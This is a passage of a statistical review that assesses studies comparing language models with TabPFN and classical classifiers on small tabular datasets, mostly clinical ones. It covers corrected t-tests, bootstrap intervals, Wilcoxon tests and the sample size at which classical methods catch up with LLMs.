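Many studies repeatedly split one table at random into training and test rows, then apply a paired t-test to the differences between two models' scores. The test divides the standard deviation of these differences by $\sqrt{R}$, where $R$ is the number of splits, which is correct only if the splits are independent. A thousand splits of 462 patients would make the standard error tiny, even though every split reuses the same patients.

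Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, criticised common tests for ignoring the variation due to the choice of training set. Their corrected test replaces $1/R$ with a larger factor:

$$\text{Var}(\bar d) \approx \left(\frac{1}{R} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)s_d^2$$

This follows from the formula for correlated runs, after correcting for the fact that correlated results look too similar, which makes $s_d^2$ underestimate the variance of a single run by a factor of $1-\rho$. Because the correlation $\rho$ is unknown, the method assumes it equals the share of rows used for testing, $n_{\text{test}}/(n_{\text{test}}+n_{\text{train}})$. If splits differ in size, the Python function *corrected_resampled_ttest* in digimatchem uses the average ratio.

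For ten splits with 90% of the rows for training, the factor rises from 0.10 to 0.21 and the interval becomes 45% wider, which is a sensible adjustment. But with ten training rows, 400 test rows and nine draws, the factor is 1/9 + 40, or about 40.1. If $s_d$ is 0.08, the standard error is 0.51 and the 95% interval is wider than ±1. Two AUCs can't differ by more than 1, so no difference could be statistically significant.

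The problem is that the rule assumes a correlation of 400/410, or 0.98, as if two models trained on different patients would differ by almost the same amount every time. This may be roughly true when thousands of training rows produce stable models, but models trained on ten patients vary a great deal. In the sepsis example, the shared test rows contribute a variance of 0.037² and the training draws contribute 0.08², so the correlation is only about 0.18. That gives a standard error of 0.046, compared with 0.027 for the plain t-test and 0.51 for the corrected one.

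### Intervals for the average and for a single study

The bootstrap that Bigan and Dufour used avoids guessing the correlation. For the average difference, it works like this:

1. Resample the patients with replacement from the common sample, keeping the number with each outcome fixed.
2. Resample the nine training folds with replacement.
3. For each chosen fold, compare the two methods on the resampled patients who weren't in that fold.
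4. Average the nine differences.

After 5,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages form the confidence interval. The procedure reuses the models' saved scores, so it requires no new predictions.

For the prediction interval, each repetition picks one fold at random and resamples its test patients. The middle 95% of 20,000 such results shows the range of results that a single study with one training set might get. This interval is wider because it doesn't average over the folds.

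With only nine folds, the bootstrap interval for the average and the prediction interval are both probably somewhat too narrow, especially for the classical methods, which depend most on the training draw. The bootstrap interval is about 20% narrower than a t-interval would be for the part of the uncertainty that comes from training draws. The prediction interval can't include a training set worse than the worst of the nine, but a tenth draw would fall outside the range of the first nine 20% of the time.

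The LLMs' AUCs varied much less across training sets than the classical methods' did, which matters to a hospital with only one set of ten patients. Suppose two methods both have an average AUC of 0.80, with standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.01. The less stable method falls below 0.70 on about one training set in ten, while the stable one almost never does. The hospital couldn't find out whether its training set was one of the bad ones, because it has no patients to spare for testing. Bigan and Dufour suggest sharing such a model with other hospitals, which could test it on their own patients.

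A stable LLM can still be inaccurate. An LLM that ignored the labelled patients would also be very stable, and if its medical knowledge were wrong for a particular hospital, a different set of ten patients wouldn't correct it. The classical methods came close to the LLMs or beat them with some training sets, but not with most.

### Tests across many tables

More draws from one table can't show that a method works on other tables. To test that claim, the researcher averages the results over draws within each table and counts each table as one observation, so 13 tables with ten seeds each provide 13 observations, not 130.

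*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing two methods. The test ranks the differences between the two methods' scores on each table by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks separately for the tables where each method was ahead. If neither method is better, the two sums should be similar.

On the 13 classification tables that Yang and colleagues used, TabPFN had an average AUC of 0.737 with 16 labelled rows, while TABLET, a method that gives GPT-4o written instructions, had 0.721. TABLET nevertheless had the higher AUC on eight of the 13 tables. In a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, the ranks of the differences add up to 62 for TABLET's eight wins and 29 for TabPFN's five. The exact two-sided p-value is 0.27, so there is no clear difference by this test.

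TabPFN's higher average comes entirely from NHANES, a health survey table, where it scored 0.999 and TABLET scored 0.531. TABLET's score there is probably a copying error. At 4, 8 and 16 rows, its published AUCs for NHANES match its AUCs for a table of soybean varieties to three decimals, and so do LIFT's. Without NHANES, TABLET's average is 0.022 higher than TabPFN's, and the p-value is 0.08. The Wilcoxon test reduces the effect of such an outlier, because the gap of 0.468 counts for only one rank more than the next largest gap, 0.073. A researcher should still look at the individual differences before running any test.

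Rounding can weaken the test by creating ties, according to lecture slides from the University of Auckland. AUCs published to two decimals, like those in *TabLLM*, are therefore not ideal for it.

The number of tables also limits how small the p-value can be. If one method wins on all $n$ tables, the two-sided p-value is $2/2^n$, the smallest possible. That is 0.25 for three tables and 0.06 for five, so at least six are needed for a p-value below 0.05. According to Bouthillier and colleagues, machine learning papers typically use only three to five datasets. With so few, they favour testing each dataset separately, correcting for the number of tests, and accepting a method only if it improves on every dataset.

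Holm's method is one such correction. Grushina and colleagues used it when they tested five LLMs against random guessing. The method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first one above its threshold. Suppose the p-values are 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.200. The first two are significant, but 0.020 is above 0.05/3, so the remaining three are not. Without the correction, four would have counted as significant.

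Multiple comparisons are less of a concern when the results all point the same way. Bigan and Dufour compared two LLMs with five other methods on three tables at three training sizes, for a total of 90 AUC comparisons. If there were no real differences, about two of the 95% intervals would favour the LLM by chance. The LLMs were significantly ahead in all 50 comparisons that used either 10 training patients on any table or 20 on the sepsis and stomach cancer tables. These comparisons aren't independent because they share patients, but the number of tests alone is unlikely to explain the LLMs' lead.

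For more than two methods, Demšar recommends the Friedman test, which compares their average ranks, followed by tests of individual pairs. Average ranks do not reflect the size of the differences. If an LLM beats XGBoost by 0.001 AUC on seven tables and loses by 0.15 on three, it has the better average rank (1.3 against 1.7), although its average AUC is 0.044 lower.

Average ranks also depend on which other methods are included. Suppose an LLM beats XGBoost on six tables out of ten, so their average ranks are 1.4 and 1.6. The researcher then adds three variants of XGBoost, which score below both methods on those six tables and between XGBoost and the LLM on the other four. The LLM's average rank worsens to 2.6 while XGBoost's stays at 1.6, even though neither method's predictions have changed. A paper that reports average ranks should therefore also report the paired differences in AUC for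 every table.

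## What the comparisons have found

The results of six comparisons from 2025 and 2026 range from a clear win for LLMs to a large loss. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how much data each method had to learn from. The LLMs and the classical methods learned from the same ten patients in one study, while in another GPT-4 was given at most five examples and the model it was compared with was trained on about 354,000 records.

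### Ten or twenty patients

The best evidence for LLMs comes from Bigan and Dufour. They compared GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B with logistic regression, random forest, LightGBM, TabPFN and TabICL on the sepsis, stomach cancer and leukaemia tables. They used nine training sets of each size.

With ten training patients, the LLMs' average AUCs were between 0.78 and 0.94, and both LLMs did significantly better than all five other methods on all three tables. With 20, they still did significantly better than every other method on sepsis and stomach cancer, but not on leukaemia. The other methods needed about 50 patients to match the AUCs the LLMs reached with ten. Results on three other metrics, including balanced accuracy, were similar, although a few of the differences were not significant.

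The study meets most of the conditions of a fair test. Every method learned from the same rows, the tables were newer than the LLMs' knowledge cutoffs, and the confidence intervals for the paired differences account for variation in both the training and the test patients. The weakest part is the tuning of the three classical baselines, which relied on leave-one-out AUCs. LightGBM may also have been unable to learn anything from 10 or 20 patients. Bigan and Dufour gave the rarer class more weight but left every other LightGBM setting outside their search at its default, so unless the search included the minimum leaf size, LightGBM could not split samples that small.

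Neither problem affects the LLMs' lead over TabPFN and TabICL. But the study did not include XGBoost, and three medical tables with familiar measurements are a narrow basis for a general claim. Both authors work for TinyPred, a company in this field, so an independent replication would be useful.

Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) found a result in the same direction on one of the two hospital datasets in *ClinicRealm*, but their evidence is much weaker. They compared LLMs including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 with 11 conventional models, among them random forest and XGBoost. They trained each conventional model once on the full training data (thousands of patients in one dataset and 140 in the other) and once on only ten patients, five with each outcome.

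GPT-4o had the highest AUC of the LLMs, 0.86, for predicting death in hospital from MIMIC-IV, a large set of records from a Boston hospital. The best conventional model trained on ten patients was AdaCare, a neural network for patient records, with 0.80. GPT-4o's result was reported as zero-shot, but the prompt contained example cases. Without them, its AUC was 0.76, below AdaCare's.

Only 17 of the 200 test patients died. By the Hanley-McNeil formula, each of these AUCs has a standard error of about 0.06. If the two AUCs have a correlation of 0.5, their difference also has a standard error of about 0.06, so the gap is no larger than its standard error. Choosing the best of many LLMs and prompts by their test scores also makes the winner look better than it is. The published intervals come from resampling the test patients, so they don't include the variation due to which ten patients were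 used to train the conventional models.

The other dataset covers 485 COVID-19 patients from Tongji Hospital. CatBoost reached 0.99 on it with only ten training patients, which left the LLMs almost no room to do better. Ten patients may have been enough because the models got measurements from the whole hospital stay, including the last ones before a patient died. Predicting death from these is much easier than predicting it on the day of admission.

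### TabLens, from no labelled rows to 64

Grushina and colleagues' TabLens covers many more subjects, from credit risk to steel faults. It includes 24 older public tables and eight published after October 2024, with 4 to 44 columns each. The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, three Qwen3 models and GLM-4.7 Flash, all small or inexpensive, and drew the labelled rows five times for each training size.

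The paper concludes that the larger of these LLMs do about as well without any labelled rows as TabPFN-3 Plus does with 16, but it gives two different sets of averages. In a table, GPT-4o-mini averages 0.722 over all 32 datasets and TabPFN 0.732, which fits the conclusion. In the text, the averages are 0.712 and 0.753, and the best LLM, Qwen3-14B, has 0.714, which leaves TabPFN clearly ahead.

The figures in the text are more credible because they are consistent. TabPFN's 0.753 is exactly what 24 datasets at 0.772 and eight at 0.695 average out to. In the table, TabPFN's scores for the older and new datasets average out to 0.725, not 0.732. The scores by training size also agree with the text. On the 24 older datasets, they are:

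| Labelled rows (k) | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-14B | TabPFN-3 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.725 | 0.733 | n/a |
| 4 | 0.763 | 0.754 | 0.696 |
| 8 | 0.774 | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| 16 | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.772 |
| 32 | 0.786 | 0.792 | 0.814 |
| 64 | 0.792 | 0.801 | 0.845 |

By these figures, the LLM's prior knowledge is worth about eight or nine labelled rows, not 16. That is still useful, but the estimate may be slightly high because the researchers flipped AUCs below 0.5.

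The LLMs learned most from the first four rows and little from those after the sixteenth. Going from 16 to 64 rows raised GPT-4o-mini's AUC by 0.013 and TabPFN's by 0.073, while GLM-4.7 Flash's fell from 0.748 to 0.723.

The LLMs also led at 16 rows on the eight new tables, so their lead doesn't depend on the older tables, which they may have memorised. Qwen3-14B averaged 0.731 on the new tables and GPT-4o-mini 0.723, compared with about 0.69 for TabPFN, a larger lead than on the older tables.

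TabLens is less informative about the three classical methods. Grushina and colleagues ran logistic regression, random forest and XGBoost under the same protocol, but their tables don't give the scores. TabPFN is a hard-to-beat substitute for these methods, so an LLM that beats it with 16 rows would probably also beat a sensibly configured XGBoost, but the paper doesn't show this.

Scores also varied widely between tables, which the averages don't show. Without labelled rows, GPT-4o-mini scored below 0.60 on four of the eight new tables. On one of those four, about postpartum depression, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.53 and Qwen3-14B 0.56, but the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 0.75. A hospital with no labelled patients could not have known which of the three models to trust.

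### Tables with free text

LLMs should have a particular advantage when some columns contain sentences, because most classical methods can't use these without extra processing. Grushina and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, including job advertisements, wine reviews and recipes. They report in their abstract that LLMs given no labelled rows do better on such datasets than TabPFN given 16.

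That is true only when the models are given just the text, in which case GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.69 and TabPFN 0.54. On the complete datasets, GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.68 and TabPFN averaged 0.72 or 0.73 (the paper's tables differ).

A single dataset, feedback on online teaching, accounts for this gap. Without it, GPT-4o-mini and TabPFN are tied at 0.70. TabPFN scored 0.997 on the complete version of the dataset, but only about 0.50 on the text alone and 0.51 on the other columns alone. Two parts that are useless separately are unlikely to produce a nearly perfect score together, so the complete version may have contained a column that revealed the outcome.

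In Zhu and colleagues' study, GPT-5 predicted deaths in MIMIC-IV with an AUC of 0.81 from the structured records and 0.98 from the discharge summaries. Doctors write these summaries after the outcome, so the 0.98 reflects reading comprehension more than forecasting. Adding the structured records to the summaries lowered the AUC to 0.92.

### Dozens or hundreds of rows

The strongest negative result comes from Garnelo and Czarnecki, who gave Claude Opus 4.6 about 120 to 550 labelled rows. They used nine real and two synthetic tables with 4 to 60 columns, and split each table into training and test rows 25 times. The columns had numbers instead of names, and the prompt didn't say what the data were about.

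Their score is 0 for always guessing the most common class and 1 for matching the best classical method. Claude averaged 0.42. The competitors were logistic regression, random forest, two kinds of boosting, a Gaussian process and three versions of nearest neighbours, mostly with default settings. Defaults are reasonable at this size, so weak baselines can't explain the defeat. (XGBoost was not among them, but scikit-learn's gradient boosting works in a similar way.)

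The researchers then tried to find out why Claude did so badly. When they moved the two classes far enough apart for a simple rule to separate them, the classical methods succeeded, but Claude still covered only about 40% of the distance between guessing and a perfect score. Claude had no trouble reading the tables. When the researchers added the correct answer as an extra column, it found and copied the answer almost without error, even among 60 other columns.

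The number of columns did matter. Garnelo and Czarnecki replaced the original columns with random projections, each a randomly weighted sum of all the originals. More projected columns preserve more of the original information, so a good method's score should rise or at least stay level. All eight classical methods met this standard, but Claude's score fell by about 0.009 per added column. With 16 or more columns, Claude did no better on most datasets than guessing the most common class.

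A second experiment makes it harder to attribute Claude's decline to the data. The researchers took points that lie on a flat plane, so that two numbers describe each one completely, and spread them over up to 64 columns. The task stayed the same and the extra columns were redundant. As the number of columns grew, the classical methods again held steady or improved, while Claude got much worse.

With two columns, Claude behaved much like a nearest-neighbour method, giving each point the label of the known points around it. Its predictions agreed with a Gaussian process on 92% of test points. With more columns, none of 252 classical models agreed with Claude on more than 65% of predictions, so it isn't clear what method Claude was using.

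The comparison gave every method the same rows and excluded tables that Claude seemed to have seen in training. But it deliberately mixed the columns at random so that an LLM could not use prior knowledge about them. A mixture of age, lactate and blood pressure has no medical meaning, so the experiment tests only how well an LLM learns from the numbers. The decline with more columns was also shown in only one model, because the researchers ran their second LLM, Qwen3-235B, only on two-column data.

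Pavlidis and colleagues gave six LLM configurations roughly 40 to 120 labelled rows from three small tables and concluded that LLMs are competitive at classification. Their accuracies imply 58 test rows in total. The numbers of correct answers are:

| Method | Correct out of 58 |
|---|---|
| TabPFN | 55 |
| Logistic regression | 54 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 53 each |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52 |
| Random forest, LightGBM, CatBoost, TabICL, GPT-5 with more thinking | 51 each |
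| o3 | 49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47 |

A difference of one or two answers is too small to be meaningful in these comparisons. The results are consistent with the better LLMs being competitive, but also with a moderate advantage for either the LLMs or the conventional models. More than half of the test rows come from the iris data, which is well represented in LLM training data. This may favour the LLMs, but the researchers also standardised all values, which removed the information an LLM would need to identify an abnormally high laboratory result.

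They also reduced the training data to a quarter. On the lupus table, this left roughly 15 patients, and TabPFN still did better than GPT-5 and DeepSeek. This result conflicts with Bigan and Dufour's results at a similar size, but it is weak evidence because there were so few test patients.

### GPT-4 against thousands of records

Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with CatBoost. One task was to predict whether a patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center would go home within 24 hours. The other was to predict from MIMIC-IV whether an emergency patient would need intensive care within 24 hours. The AUCs were:

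| Method | Discharge | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3.5, five examples | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4, five examples | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| CatBoost | 0.85 | 0.89 |

CatBoost used its default settings and ten-fold cross-validation, so each model learned from about 26,000 records for the first task and 354,000 for the second. These training sets are too large for a small-sample comparison, which the study wasn't meant to be. It addresses whether GPT-4 could replace the model of a hospital that already has plenty of records, and the two LLMs tested clearly could not.

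Brown and colleagues also chose the five examples from a larger labelled set, picking patients similar to the one in question. By the usual count, the LLMs therefore had access to far more than five labels, though the extra information hardly helped GPT-4.

The published confidence intervals are too narrow. The interval for GPT-4's AUC on discharge is 0.625 to 0.634, from only 1,500 patients. It seems to describe the average of 30 bootstrap samples rather than the AUC itself, which would make it about five times too narrow. The AUC gaps are more than 0.2, so this doesn't change the conclusion.

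### LLMs that write rules

An LLM can also help to build a classifier instead of predicting each case itself. In FeatLLM, the LLM reads the task description and the labelled rows and proposes rules, such as whether a patient's glucose is above a certain level. Code turns each rule into a yes/no column, and a small model learns how much weight to give each one. In LLM Trees, the LLM writes a whole decision tree from the task description, without labelled rows. Both methods need little compute to make predictions because the LLM doesn't process each new case.

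Grushina and colleagues ran both with GPT-4o-mini on their 24 older datasets:

| Labelled rows (k) | Direct prompting | FeatLLM | LLM Trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.728 | 0.703 | 0.594 |
| 4 | 0.752 | 0.735 | 0.594 |
| 16 | 0.774 | 0.749 | 0.594 |
| 64 | 0.793 | 0.789 | 0.594 |

FeatLLM was slightly worse than prompting the LLM directly. By 64 rows it had almost caught up, but it was still well behind TabPFN's 0.845. On the eight new datasets, FeatLLM scored 0.727 with 64 rows and direct prompting scored 0.730. Having this LLM write rules saved money but didn't improve the predictions.

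Another of their experiments shows why it can make sense to let code apply the rules. They had LLMs invent datasets along with three rules that determine the labels. One rule was that a patient with glucose above 120 and a body mass index above 30 has diabetes. Given the task description and the rules, Qwen3-14B reached an AUC of 0.86, while a few lines of code applying the same rules would have reached 1.

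FORESTLLM, which uses an LLM to design decision trees, is the same kind of method. Papers on such methods often use XGBoost as a baseline, and the leaf-size limit matters as much in those comparisons as it did for TabLLM.

### Why the results differ

The six studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the outcome:

| Study | Main LLMs | Labelled rows | Columns | Main competitors | Metric | Result |
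|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigan and Dufour | GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 (2024) | 10 to 50 for all | 8 to 20, named | TabPFN, TabICL, tuned classical methods | AUC | LLMs ahead at 10 and mostly at 20 |
| Grushina and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini (2024), Qwen3 (2025) | 0 to 64 for LLMs, 4 to 64 for TabPFN | 4 to 44, named | TabPFN-3 Plus | AUC, flipped if below 0.5 | Best LLMs ahead up to 16, TabPFN from 32 |
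| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-4o (2024), GPT-5 (2025) | None or a few examples for LLMs, 10 or all for others | 17 to 75, named | AdaCare, CatBoost | AUC | Unclear at 10, conventional models ahead with all data |
| Pavlidis and colleagues | GPT-4o (2024), GPT-5 (2025) | About 40 to 120 for all | 4 to 6, named but standardised | TabPFN, default classical methods | Accuracy | No clear difference |
| Garnelo and Czarnecki | Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | About 120 to 550 for all | 4 to 60, numbered | Near-default classical methods | Accuracy | Classical methods ahead |
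| Brown and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 (2023 or earlier) | 0 or 5 for LLMs, 26,000 or more for CatBoost | About 20, named | Default CatBoost | AUC | CatBoost far ahead |

The results depended most on the number of labelled rows. LLMs did best with 20 rows or fewer, and did worse than competing models in the three studies where those models had hundreds or thousands of rows to train on. No study found that an LLM clearly outperformed a well-configured competing model with more than 50 rows of ordinary columns.

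Column names explain much of the remaining difference between the two studies. Bigan and Dufour's LLMs lost their lead when the researchers removed the names and other context, and Claude was never given any names. The studies are therefore compatible, even though people have used one to argue for LLMs and the other to argue against them. LLMs seem to learn from numbers without context no better than classical methods do when there are ten rows, and much worse when there are hundreds.

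The effect of the number of columns is less clear when the columns have names. Both LLMs did well on the sepsis table, although its 20 columns are more than the number at which Claude's accuracy fell to chance. If an LLM can identify the measurements that matter from their names, it can ignore the others, which is impossible when every column is a random mixture. Settling the question would require repeating Garnelo and Czarnecki's experiment on real columns, with and without their names, and changing nothing else.

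The two studies that report accuracy probably put LLMs at a disadvantage, because a badly placed threshold lowers accuracy but not AUC. However, this can hardly explain why Claude failed on classes that were completely separate.

Newer LLMs did not consistently do better than older ones. Without examples, GPT-4 scored about 0.09 higher than GPT-3.5 on both of Brown and colleagues' tasks. But GPT-4o had a higher AUC than GPT-5 for deaths in MIMIC-IV, and the two got the same number of answers right in Pavlidis and colleagues' tests. The oldest of the six comparisons used models that are now far out of date, so its result shouldn't be applied to LLMs in general.

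The newest main LLM in these studies is Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The results in favour of LLMs mostly come from models released in 2024, and all six studies predate models from the second half of 2026. A newer model might have more background knowledge of the columns, learn more from the labelled rows, or both. Only learning more from the rows would help with the weakness that Garnelo and Czarnecki found.

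### Where the classical methods catch up

TabLens gives the best estimate of the crossover, the number of rows at which TabPFN overtakes a language model. On the 24 older datasets, GPT-4o-mini was 0.007 ahead of TabPFN with 16 rows and 0.028 behind with 32. Qwen3-14B was 0.012 ahead with 16 rows and 0.022 behind with 32. A straight line between each model's two points, with the number of rows on a logarithmic scale, puts the crossover at about 18 rows for GPT-4o-mini and 20 for Qwen3-14B. For the weaker Qwen3-8B, it is at about 15.

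These numbers are less precise than they look, because the leads at 16 rows are tiny and the paper gives two figures for TabPFN at that size. Using 0.736 instead of 0.772 would move GPT-4o-mini's crossover to about 24 rows, though both figures put it between 16 and 32. T0, the much older LLM in *TabLLM*, had already fallen behind TabPFN by 16 rows.

Bigan and Dufour's results suggest that the crossover on medical tables comes at a larger sample size than in TabLens. With 20 patients, their LLMs were still clearly ahead on two of the three tables. With 50, the LLMs no longer had a general advantage, but the classical methods hadn't clearly overtaken them. The difference from TabLens may come from the stronger LLMs, the familiar medical measurements, or problems with tuning the baselines.

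A better LLM could move the crossover a long way, because the LLM's curve is nearly flat by then and TabPFN's rises slowly. If GPT-4o-mini's AUC were 0.03 higher at every training size, the crossover would move from 18 rows to about 34, and if it were 0.05 higher, to about 60. Improvements in TabPFN or the classical methods would likewise move the crossover back toward fewer rows.

The sample size at which a conventional model overtakes an LLM depends just as much on the baseline. An LLM stays ahead until about 40 rows, however little prior knowledge it has, if the baseline is a LightGBM model that can't split. The point at which logistic regression or XGBoost with suitable settings overtakes recent LLMs is uncertain, because TabLens doesn't give those scores and Bigan and Dufour didn't test XGBoost.

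The number of labelled rows a classical method needs to overtake a language model differs from table to table. GPT-4o-mini classified the stars almost perfectly with no labelled rows, so no classical method could noticeably outperform it there. On a table of machine failures it scored 0.55, and a classical method might overtake it after the first few rows. An average of 16 to 32 rows is consistent with both results.
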